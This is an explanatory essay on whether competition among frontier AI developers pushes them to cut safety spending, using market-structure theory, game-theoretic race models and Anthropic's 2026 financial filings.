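# Competition between AI developers: market power, Cold War rivalry and the incentive to cut safety

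## What does perfect competition mean, and why would it squeeze out safety spending?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence compete for customers, researchers, computing power and investment, and governments increasingly treat the outcome as a matter of economic and strategic importance. Most of the concern is about frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Competition among them gives users better and cheaper systems. It may also tempt them to skimp on safety effort, meaning time, money or computing power spent on lowering the chance of harm rather than on capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

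The strength of that pressure depends on the kind of competition. Economists usually start from an extreme case, perfect competition. No AI market matches it, but it is a useful starting point because a firm in a perfectly competitive market goes out of business if it pays for safety its customers cannot see.

### How entry drives price down to cost

In perfect competition, many sellers offer the same product, and each is too small to move the price. Buyers treat one seller's product as a perfect substitute for another's. Macmillan's *Market Structures and Perfect Competition in the Short Run* points out that this is closer to the truth for nails or bananas than for smartphones. Anyone can start or stop selling, and buyers know what they are getting and what everyone charges. The trade also has no effect on outsiders, a condition that matters less for the price than for whether the result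 is a good one.

Suppose each unit costs $1.00 to supply, including the normal return investors need to keep their money in the business, and sells for $1.20. The extra 20 cents is rent, or profit above the normal return. It attracts new sellers, who can make the identical product at the same cost and can win customers only by charging less. Sellers keep entering until the price falls to $1.00 and the rent is gone. If the price drops below $1.00, some sellers leave, supply shrinks and the price rises again.

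So price ends up equal to marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, and rent ends up at zero. Where costs vary with output, University of Hawaii's *Entry and Exit Decisions in the Long Run* gives the more general result: entry and exit push the price down to the lowest average cost at which anyone can produce. (A model that costs a fortune to train before the first sale already fits this picture badly.)

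### A careful firm among careless ones

Suppose a unit of AI service costs $1.00 to supply and safety effort adds $0.10. At a price of $1.00, a firm that makes the effort loses $0.10 per unit, or $100,000 on a million units. It cannot charge $1.10, because buyers cannot tell whether a seller has made the effort and would see only the same product at a higher price. It also has no past excess profits to cover the loss. It must drop the safety effort or fail, so the only firms left in the market are those operating without it, whatever their founders intended.

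Now suppose something keeps newcomers out, so the price stays at $1.50. Sellers here have market power, the ability to hold price above marginal cost without losing all their customers. The careless firm earns 50 cents a unit and the careful firm earns 40. Being careful reduces the owners' profit, but the firm survives.

The careful firm suffers because it spends more than its rivals, not because of the expense itself. If a law made every seller spend the ten cents, the price would settle at $1.10, buyers would pay for the safety, and no firm would fail for providing it.

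The argument predates the AI industry. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) applied it to child labour, corruption and manipulated company earnings. He argued that where misconduct cuts costs, competition lowers prices and owners' incomes, so owners spend less on ethical conduct. He also thought competition might be good for ethics in the long run, because it promotes growth and richer people will pay more for decent behaviour. This is more reassuring about child labour than about a harm that occurs before incomes have grown.

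Competition also weakens the moral case for restraint. In *Incentives and Ethics*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2019) describe the "replacement excuse", that if I don't do it, somebody else will. In a perfectly competitive market the excuse is true, because when one seller withdraws a carelessly made product, people buy just as much of it from others. Dewatripont and Tirole cite earlier theoretical work that found conditions under which a competitive economy produces exactly the same allocation whether people care about others or are selfish.

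*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper, argues that a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be preferable to breakneck competition, because society would have time to understand and regulate the technology. The argument depends on the developer being responsible, since a firm with market power can afford to work on safety but may not want to.

### Able to pay, but with no reason to

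Take a safety measure that costs 10 and prevents an expected harm of 100. (Expected harm is the size of a harm times its probability, so this could be a one-in-ten chance of an accident that costs 1,000.) Of that 100, the firm itself would bear 5, through lawsuits and lost customers. Society as a whole gains 90 if the firm adopts the measure. The firm loses 5, so a firm that cares only about profit declines. A monopolist with profits of 10,000 declines too, because being rich does nothing to the comparison between 10 and 5. In general such a firm adopts a measure only if

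*share of the harm it bears × expected harm prevented > cost of the measure,*

and here the share would have to exceed 10%, where it is in fact 5%.

The other 95 is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* gives the example of chlordecone, a pesticide that banana growers in Guadeloupe and Martinique used from 1972 to 1993. It lowered the growers' costs, but it also washed into rivers and the sea, ruined the fisheries and poisoned people who ate the fish. The growers considered the price of the pesticide and the value of the extra bananas, but not the damage to the fishing communities. A perfectly competitive market gives an efficient result only if the trade affects nobody but buyers and sellers, so changing the amount of competition would not have fixed this.

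AI developers would probably bear only a small share of any harm they caused. Bengio and colleagues note that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source, and that it remains uncertain how well existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. One of their examples is sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, where the victim is usually not the developer's customer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, add that liability for very large harms is limited because a company cannot pay out more than it has. A firm worth 50 loses at most 50 in a disaster that costs 1,000, so it may give the worst outcomes too little weight even under strict liability.

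Market power does make a difference if the owner has a conscience. In the example, an owner who counted other people's losses at a little over five cents on the dollar would adopt the measure, since 5.3% of 95 is about 5, which closes the gap. A monopolist can afford to act on a scruple that mild, but a firm with no rent cannot. However, Askell and colleagues judge that a company sure of keeping out all future competitors would probably have weaker market incentives to develop responsibly, though it would still have some.

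### When buyers can see safety and will pay for it

Both examples would end differently if customers rewarded care. If buyers could verify the ten-cent safety effort and valued it at 15 cents, the careful firm would charge $1.10, and the careless firm would have to charge less than $0.95 to keep its customers. That is below its cost, so competition would drive the careless firm out of business. If buyers valued the effort at only 6 cents, no firm would supply it. Competition pushes sellers to provide only as much safety as buyers can see and will pay for.

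Askell and colleagues describe this as the standard view in the law and economics of product safety, but doubt that it fully applies to AI. Customers cannot inspect a neural network for safety, just as passengers cannot inspect aviation software. Customers could wait to see which products cause accidents, but that works poorly when an accident might be irreversible. Their willingness to pay for safety also doesn't reflect harm to bystanders.

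*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much safety the market can produce when firms do bear the cost of accidents. In the model, a single AI provider sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such errors by paying for more safety training.

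Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, and that business adds to its own profit but not to the industry's. By Tsoy's formulas, if five agencies offer services halfway between unrelated and identical, an agency gains about 2.3 times as much from a small cut in its own costs as the industry does.

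Adding competitors has the opposite effect. Going from two agencies to five lowers each one's gain from the same cut by about a third, because each spreads the cost of the training over fewer sales. Tsoy also finds that the provider may invest too little in safety, because its fees capture only part of the benefit to the agencies.

This qualifies the simple story that competition squeezes out safety spending, but only to a limited extent. The model covers everyday errors but leaves out catastrophic risks, and it assumes that access to AI does not let one business drive out the rest. We would most expect the market to work under these conditions.

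### From many sellers to a few rivals

In perfect competition, no firm needs to think about any other firm in particular, but in an oligopoly, a market with a few sellers, each firm must consider what the others do. Economists usually analyze oligopolies with game theory. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between a careful release and a hasty one. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

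| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 from haste and 3 from care. If B is hasty, A gets 2 from haste and 1 from care. A does better by being hasty whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both are hasty and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Mutual haste is the only Nash equilibrium.

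In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The players did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash replied that a long series of rounds is a different game from a single round, because a player can punish the other for what they did in the previous round. Askell and colleagues accordingly expect cooperation to be easier among firms that meet repeatedly, and harder if AI advances so fast that the contest is close to a single round.

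Suppose the firm that is hasty alone gets 2 in the table instead of 4, perhaps because a hasty product is likely to fail and ruin its maker. Care is now the best reply to care, and haste is still the best reply to haste, so there are two equilibria. This is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show it. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

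The difference matters because trust can make care the better choice in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful gives A an expected payoff of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, haste gives 2 + 2*p*, which is higher by 1 however much A trusts B. In the stag hunt, haste gives 2, so A should be careful whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful too.

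A price war between two firms can have the same payoffs as the first table. The public gains when firms fail to cooperate on prices, but it may be harmed when they fail to cooperate on safety.

### Competing for customers and racing for a prize

A careful firm gives up some of today's sales or profit. Safety work also takes time, and how much the delay matters depends on what the firm would gain by being first. A race is a contest in which finishing first is worth much more than finishing second. The prize is what the winner gains over the losers, whether profit, military advantage or influence.

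Suppose extra testing would lower a developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to 40% and reduce its expected losses from accidents by 5. If first place is worth 100 and second place 90, the developer's expected prize falls by a tenth of 10, which is 1, so the testing is worth doing. If second place is worth only 10, the expected prize falls by a tenth of 90, which is 9, so the same testing is not worth doing, even though the danger is the same.

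It is unclear how much AI development resembles a race. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that there may be no finishing line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead. But even a market far from perfect competition can push firms to cut safety. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argued that markets with high fixed costs, low marginal costs and network effects (a product gains value as more people use it) tend to discourage safety investment. It based this argument on economic principles and evidence from other fields, and acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in AI were lacking.

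Whether developers can afford safety is therefore a separate question from whether they have a reason to spend money on it. What they can afford depends on prices, profits and how long investors will wait. Their reasons to spend depend on who bears the harm, what buyers can see, how large the prize is and what the people in charge care about. The seller at $1.00 may want to be careful but be unable to pay for it. The monopolist who turns down a measure costing 10 could have paid for it a thousand times over.

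## How competitive is the market for frontier AI?

Frontier developers face more competition than a monopolist, who can pay for safety, but less than the seller at $1.00, who has no money to spare for it. The market fails most of the conditions for perfect competition because there are few developers, their products differ, and they spend enormous sums before making a sale. Yet prices have fallen fast, and no developer has kept the lead for long. Economists and lawyers disagree about whether this competition will last.

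### The conditions one by one

Perfect competition needs many sellers, each too small to affect the price. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) count three companies at the leading edge (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and "maybe" a fourth, Elon Musk's xAI. Sales have been even more concentrated. According to Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 went to OpenAI, 7% to Google DeepMind and 30% to Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models.

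Perfect competition also requires identical products. Korinek and Vipra looked at a leaderboard on which users compare two models' answers to the same request. In November 2024 the top model, from OpenAI, had a 55% chance of beating the second, from Google DeepMind, and a 58% chance of beating the fourth, from Anthropic. Those odds are close to even, but they are averages, and the models can still differ in ways that matter to particular buyers. Goldstein and Salib note that ChatGPT may solve a maths problem that Claude can't, while Claude may write better code, and that some people prefer one model's manner. Buyers like these won't switch over a small difference in price, which gives each seller a little market power.

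Entry is easier than the expense of the business would suggest. Two start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, overtook Google, which had looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. Google had plenty of money and computers, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and it had a top-three model 17 months later. But an entrant needs a lot of money. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and outside guesses for GPT-5 run to $1 billion. An entrant also needs specialised chips, and Nvidia sold about 90% of these in 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief.

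A competitive market also requires buyers to know what they are getting and what every seller charges. Buyers of AI can look up list prices and benchmark scores, but large customers negotiate discounts in private, and nobody can inspect a model for safety. The last condition, that the trade affects no outsiders, is not met for the reasons already given.

It is partly true that frontier AI products are close substitutes and that well-funded newcomers can enter the market. These two conditions can be enough for fierce price competition. In the Bertrand model, two sellers of an identical product undercut each other until the price reaches marginal cost. Korinek and Vipra thought in late 2024 that the AI market was close to this, because many observers believed that prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

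### Why the market might concentrate

Korinek and Vipra nonetheless worried that the competition would not last. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a model and a smaller one to adapt it to a particular use, but little to answer each query. A developer with twice as many customers therefore spreads the same training cost over twice the sales. Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because a single model can edit text, check code and plan a holiday, which lets its owner enter many lines of business at little extra cost.

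The fixed cost of staying at the frontier keeps growing. Spending on computing power for leading models roughly tripled each year over the fifteen years before Korinek and Vipra's paper. The faster this cost grows, the fewer firms a market of a given size can support. Suppose the industry earns $10 billion a year above the cost of running its models, and each firm must spend $2 billion a year to stay at the frontier. Five firms can cover their costs. If the industry's earnings double to $20 billion and the cost per firm triples to $6 billion, only three can survive. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether the cost or the market will grow faster.

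Newcomers also struggle to hire researchers and gather data. Researchers want to work where they will have plenty of computing power and good colleagues, so an entrant has to pay them a premium to move. Data is getting harder to collect for free. One study that Korinek and Vipra cite found that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software.

Some companies own several stages of production, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs its own AI chips, trains models on them and puts the models into Gmail and its office software. An integrated company can cut rivals off from inputs or customers. In 2024 OpenAI depended on Microsoft for its cloud computing while Microsoft was developing competing models. But integration can also help buyers, because one company adds one markup where two companies would add two. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google's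 chips have also given Nvidia some competition. Few companies can afford to integrate this way. The OECD puts the capital spending of the five largest American technology firms at $400 billion in 2025, with a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

A developer with more users also collects more data, which could improve its model and attract still more users. Korinek and Vipra consider this effect weaker than in social media, because one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT, and user data is not the main source of improvement. They are more concerned that a developer with better in-house models could use them to speed up its research and build each new model sooner, until no competitor can catch up.

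This looked speculative in 2024 but looks much less so now. In November 2026 Anthropic warned prospective investors that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

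Today's price competition doesn't rule out a concentrated market later. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many firms entered those markets in the hope of monopoly profits and took heavy losses for years. After a shake-out, the survivors earned those profits.

### When one firm is cheaper than two

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, the condition is

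*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂).

If training a model costs *F* and each query costs *c*, one firm can answer all *Q*₁ + *Q*₂ queries for *F* + *c*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂). Two firms must each train a model, so together they spend 2*F* + *c*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂). This is *F* more than one firm would spend, so the condition holds whenever *F* is greater than zero.

Competition in such a market can end with only one firm left. If two firms with the same product undercut each other until the price reaches *c*, neither recovers *F*. Eventually one of them leaves the market and the other raises its price.

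Goldstein and Salib reply that the fixed cost, *F*, matters only in relation to the size of the market. Their rough figures are $1 billion for training a model and $5 billion for answering queries, against revenue of more than $10 billion. One firm could then serve the market for $6 billion, and two could do it for $7 billion. This is still a natural monopoly by the formula, but the second firm adds only a sixth to the total cost, and buyers might gain more than that from having a choice. Goldstein and Salib therefore make a good case that AI is a *weak* natural monopoly, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title.

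The $1 billion figure is probably also too low. Korinek and Vipra note that estimates of training costs usually cover only the final run, not the trial runs before it. If a model leads for only a few months, its developer also has to start paying for the next one almost immediately. The fixed cost of staying at the frontier is therefore closer to the developer's whole annual research budget than to the cost of training one model.

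### How quickly followers catch up

Goldstein and Salib's case is strongest on firms just behind the frontier. Developers such as DeepSeek and Qwen in China and Meta in the United States have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Goldstein and Salib say these models would regularly have led the field if they had come out six months earlier. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind, so followers have kept pace even as the frontier has moved faster.

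They give two reasons why it is cheap to follow the leading developers. Better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months. Quality also rises slowly with computing power, so a model slightly worse than the best can cost far less to train.

The first reason doesn't explain much over six months. At that rate, matching the leader after six months would still cost about 60% of what the leader paid, and the cost would take more than two years to fall to a tenth. Most of the saving has to come from accepting a slightly worse model. If quality grew with the tenth root of computing power, for example, doubling quality would take about a thousand times as much computing power, while a model 10% worse than the best would need only about 35% as much as the best model did.

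DeepSeek did better than the trend. In late 2024 it reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million, about a twentieth of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-4, which V3 clearly outperformed. Critics objected that the figure left out the research that made such a cheap model possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also left out research, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did for about $5 million. That seems right for followers, but somebody still has to pay for the frontier research that they build on.

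DeepSeek was one of many developers to pass GPT-4. OpenAI had a clear technical lead in September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra wrote the first version of their paper. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models better than the original GPT-4.

Goldstein and Salib also think that user data matters less than it did. Developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This requires well-designed problems more than records of customers' conversations. Goldstein and Salib allow that data from real workplaces could become important when models learn jobs that are hard to simulate, such as an electrician's. Korinek and Vipra had already discounted user data too. They describe computing power and skilled engineers as scarce, and reinforcement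 learning needs both.

Followers limit what the leaders can charge. For example, an open-weight model might do a task for $1 in running costs and produce a result worth $10 to the customer, a gain of $9. If a frontier model's better result is worth $14, its developer can charge up to $5, because above that price the customer gains more from the open-weight model. Once a new open-weight model does the task equally well for the same $1, the most anyone can charge falls to $1, and the frontier developer needs a better product to charge more.

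Open-weight models don't limit prices for tasks that none of them can do, where only competition from other frontier developers holds prices down. The limit also depends on companies continuing to give models away. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta did so partly because it earns its money from advertising and partly because its first Llama model was too far behind to attract attention any other way. Either reason could disappear. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the limit also depends on relations between China and the United States.

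### Falling prices and changing leaders

OECD figures support the view that competition is strong. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work rose from 9 to 47, and the number of models available rose from 22 to 453.

Most of those developers are nowhere near the frontier, so the OECD also tracks who offers the best value. For each month, it finds the cheapest model at every level of quality, and it calls these models the AI Economic Frontier. It measures quality with an index of benchmark scores, and price as the cost per token (a word or part of a word) when customers use the model through the cloud. The number of developers with a model on the AI Economic Frontier has risen from two to eight in the past three years.

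The count of eight developers on the OECD's frontier is consistent with Goldstein and Salib's count of three or four, because a developer can reach that frontier with the cheapest model of middling quality, even if it is far from the best. The OECD finds that most developers keep their place on this frontier for only a few months. Citing *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Demirer and colleagues, it adds that the turnover affects both big technology companies and specialised AI developers.

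Prices have fallen accordingly. The OECD's quality-adjusted index dropped by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Goldstein and Salib give the example of OpenAI, which charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025.

Lower token prices have not necessarily reduced customers' bills. The OECD warns that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens per task. If the price per token drops by 80% but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Falling prices also don't necessarily mean that developers earn little, because their costs have been falling too. Working out what a developer earns requires its accounts.

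### What one developer earns

Anthropic published its accounts when it applied to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on 26 October and added its third-quarter results a week later.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7bn | $6.4bn | −$1.7bn |
| April to June | $11.6bn | $10.6bn | +$1.0bn |
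| July to September | $17.0bn | $17.5bn | −$0.6bn |

(The first-quarter costs and loss are the half-year totals minus the second quarter. Small mismatches come from rounding.)

Anthropic's accounts also show a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, nearly all of it from notes that investors could convert into Anthropic shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss, although it involves no cash payment. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over those six months, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

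When considering safety spending, it helps to separate what Anthropic earns by running its models from what remains after it pays for research. Tully reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power and had revenue of $11.6 billion. If all of that computing had gone to answering customers' queries, Anthropic would have kept 52 cents of each dollar of revenue, before other costs of serving customers such as support staff. If some of it went to training and research, the margin on serving customers was higher. In Bertrand's model the margin would be zero. So whatever was true in 2024, by mid-2026 at least one frontier developer was charging far more than it cost to run its models.

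Research, salaries and other costs used up most of that margin. Anthropic made an operating profit of 8% of revenue in the second quarter and a loss of 3% in the third. Rijo quotes the company as attributing the loss to $5.0 billion spent on computing power at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's preferred measure of profit, which also leaves out pay in shares, fell from 19% of revenue to 15%. That measure somewhat overstates profit, since paying staff in shares is a cost to the other shareholders.

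The shortage of computing power may help explain why the margin on serving customers is so wide. A developer that has no spare computing power gains little from undercutting its rivals, because it can't serve the customers it wins. If so, margins could shrink as new data centres open.

There are already some signs of price pressure. Nolan reports that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, and higher usage added many times that amount.

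It is harder to tell how readily buyers switch. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. But Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. Even so, quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's, which would mean that business moves between developers when the lead changes. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation.

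### How much money that leaves

The market for frontier AI looks like a contested oligopoly with falling prices. A few firms sell the best models for well above the cost of running them. Each lead lasts for months, and as followers catch up, the leaders can charge less and less for their older models. The leaders spend most of what they earn on developing the next one. The market could still become a monopoly, most plausibly if one developer's models began to speed up its research much more than its rivals' models sped up theirs. Followers can catch up cheaply because the leader's advances reach them within months, but a leader that kept its best model to itself could pull ahead before its advances spread.

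For now, frontier developers are not in the position of the seller at $1.00. Anthropic had access to $146.6 billion at the end of September, including an available credit line. Much of this came from investors, who put in $65 billion in May alone. The company could clearly afford a safety programme costing 1% of its third-quarter revenue, or $170 million a quarter.

A frontier developer can hire many more safety researchers without much strain, but a long delay could put it in financial difficulty. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Tully found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% by value of the $630 billion of these contracts listed in the October filing. Williams estimates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars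 to recoup what it has committed. If it delayed a model for more testing and lost a tenth of one quarter's revenue, the loss would be $1.7 billion, about three times its third-quarter operating loss, and its computing bill would stay the same.

Goldstein and Salib put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion, and note that frontier companies were then losing a lot of money because of research and expansion. Google can support its models with income from its other businesses. Anthropic has more legal freedom than most developers to give up profit. It is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose, and a trust with no financial stake in the company generally has the power to elect a majority of its directors.

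Tougher competition could leave developers with large revenues but little ability to absorb extra costs. Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep only 1% as profit. Each would still make $100 billion, far more than anyone now spends on making AI safe. But a company would lose money if its costs rose by just over 1% and its rivals' costs did not.

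## Why do a few large developers race instead of easing off?

A company with market power can charge well above its running costs, which leaves it money to spend without risking its survival. If only a few developers build the most advanced models, each should earn enough to test its models for longer and hire more safety researchers. But these developers are also competing for the far larger profits they expect from later models, and that competition can use up the spare money.

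Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how much goes this way. In the first half of 2026, Kahn reports, the company spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers, out of revenue of $16.3 billion. Of the $13.9 billion that remained, it spent $9.7 billion, or 70%, on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. (Some of that presumably went to safety research, which the total does not separate.)

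### What a contest does to the prize

Economists call the standard model a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study lobbying. Several firms compete for a prize worth *V*, and spending works like buying lottery tickets. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the money spent. If firm *i* spends *x*ᵢ and everyone together spends *X*, its expected profit is

*V* × *x*ᵢ/*X* − *x*ᵢ.

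An extra dollar raises the firm's chance of winning by (*X* − *x*ᵢ)/*X*², so it keeps spending until *V*(*X* − *x*ᵢ)/*X*² has fallen to 1, where the last dollar brings in exactly a dollar. With *n* identical firms, *X* is *nx*, and solving for *x* gives

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

When three firms compete for a $90 billion prize, each spends $20 billion. Together they spend $60 billion, two-thirds of the prize. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth $30 billion on average, so its expected profit is $10 billion.

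| Firms | Each spends | All spend | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $90bn |
| 2 | $22.5bn | $45bn | $22.5bn |
| 3 | $20bn | $60bn | $10bn |
| 10 | $8.1bn | $81bn | $0.9bn |

Total spending is *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*, which approaches the whole prize as the number of firms grows.

The three firms would do better if they all halved their spending to $10 billion. Each would keep the same one-in-three chance of winning, and its expected profit would double to $20 billion. But if two of them did this, the third would do best by spending about $22 billion, for an expected profit of about $25 billion, so each has a reason to break an agreement to halve spending.

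Even in this contest a firm expects to make money on average, so racing does not by itself make safety unaffordable. The average is a little misleading, though, because one firm ends up $70 billion ahead while the other two lose $20 billion each. All three also have to raise the money to compete before they know who has won.

The arithmetic depends on strong assumptions: the firms are identical, agree on the size of the prize, can raise whatever money they need, and choose their spending once, at the same time. It also assumes that losers get nothing, which is doubtful for AI because the runner-up still has a good product to sell. If each loser earned $60 billion, the firms would be competing for the other $30 billion, and each would spend only about $6.7 billion.

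The lottery rule could instead understate the advantage of outspending a rival. If a firm that spends twice as much as a rival has 2.8 times the rival's chance of winning, rather than twice, three firms would spend $30 billion each, and their combined spending would equal the value of the prize.

Firms also spend in proportion to what they think the prize is worth. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has been telling investors that its potential market is $30 trillion. That is the revenue all sellers together might earn, so any one firm's prize is much smaller. But a firm that believes even a fraction of that figure will spend accordingly.

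### Do more rivals bring the discovery sooner?

Patent-race models are like Tullock contests, except that spending affects when someone wins as well as who. A firm that spends *x* has a discovery rate of *h*(*x*), where a rate of 0.5 a year means an average wait of two years. The first firm to make the discovery takes the prize. A firm's chance of eventually winning is its own rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates, which is Tullock's formula with discovery rates in place of spending.

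Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, had each firm pay once, at the start. If the rivals' combined rate is *a* and the interest rate is *r*, its expected profit is

*V h*(*x*)/(*a* + *h*(*x*) + *r*) − *x*.

An extra rival makes each firm less likely to win, so each spends less. The discovery still comes sooner on average because more firms are looking for it.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one thing. Their firms pay a fixed cost *F* to enter and then *x* per year until somebody succeeds, so expected profit becomes

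(*V h*(*x*) − *x*)/(*a* + *h*(*x*) + *r*) − *F*.

Now an extra rival makes each firm spend *more*. A firm that doesn't win today can still win tomorrow, which makes winning today less urgent. More rivals reduce the value of that later chance, so winning today matters more. Faster rivals also shorten the time the firm has to keep spending.

For example, suppose the prize is $90 billion, the interest rate is 10%, and a firm spending *x* billion dollars has a discovery rate of 0.1√*x* per year, so quadrupling its spending doubles the rate.

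| Firms | Loury: each pays once | Average wait | Lee and Wilde: each pays per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $11.1bn | 1.5 years | $10.6bn | 1.5 years |
| 3 | $9.5bn | 1.1 years | $13.6bn | 0.9 years |
| 10 | $3.9bn | 0.5 years | $18.2bn | 0.2 years |

AI developers pay for salaries and training runs for as long as they stay in the race, as in Lee and Wilde's version, but computing contracts signed years ahead are closer to Loury's single payment. This mix makes it hard to say whether another frontier developer makes the existing ones spend more or less. In both versions, an additional developer makes the discovery come sooner.

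Developing an invention faster is not necessarily better for society, even if the invention is harmless. Lee and Wilde list among Loury's conclusions that free entry can draw more firms into a race than would be best for society. This happens when research has increasing returns at first, so that small efforts achieve disproportionately little. Each entrant considers its own chance of winning and ignores how much it reduces the chances of others.

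Dasgupta and Stiglitz, also in 1980, considered a race without luck, in which a firm's spending determines exactly when it makes the discovery. Whoever spends most is certain to win, so no second firm bothers to compete. The one firm that does the research must still spend until no profit is left for an outsider to take. If it planned to spend only $60 billion on a $90 billion prize, an outsider could spend $61 billion and win. A firm with no visible rivals can therefore race as hard as one in a crowded field, if others could easily enter.

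### When the follower gives up

In all these models, firms choose their spending once and never observe their rivals' progress. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, contrast them with a second group of models, by Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985 and 1987), in which firms watch each other's progress and respond.

A race can end early if developers can see each other's progress. Suppose A is three steps from a $90 billion prize, B is four steps away, and each step costs $20 billion. Either could make a profit alone. If both race, A needs only to match B's pace to finish first, and B loses everything it has spent. B can foresee this, so it drops out, leaving A no reason to hurry. A small lead is enough, provided A can see B catching up and respond in time. In Harris and Vickers's 1985 model, lower costs or greater patience can also lead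 a rival to drop out in this way.

The race can continue if the follower has a chance to leapfrog the leader. If B can spend $10 billion on a one-in-five chance of finishing immediately, the gamble is worth $18 billion on average, so B stays in and A must keep running. B may also stay in if A can't see how fast B is moving, because B could take the lead before A reacts. When progress depends on luck, as in Harris and Vickers's 1987 paper, the leader tends to try harder than the follower, and both try hardest when they are close together.

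AI looks much more like the race with leapfrogging. OpenAI and Anthropic both overtook Google, and leads at the frontier last only months. Developers also can't fully observe each other's progress, because they use models internally before releasing them. A company that falls behind can still earn revenue while it prepares its next attempt, and each new model starts another race.

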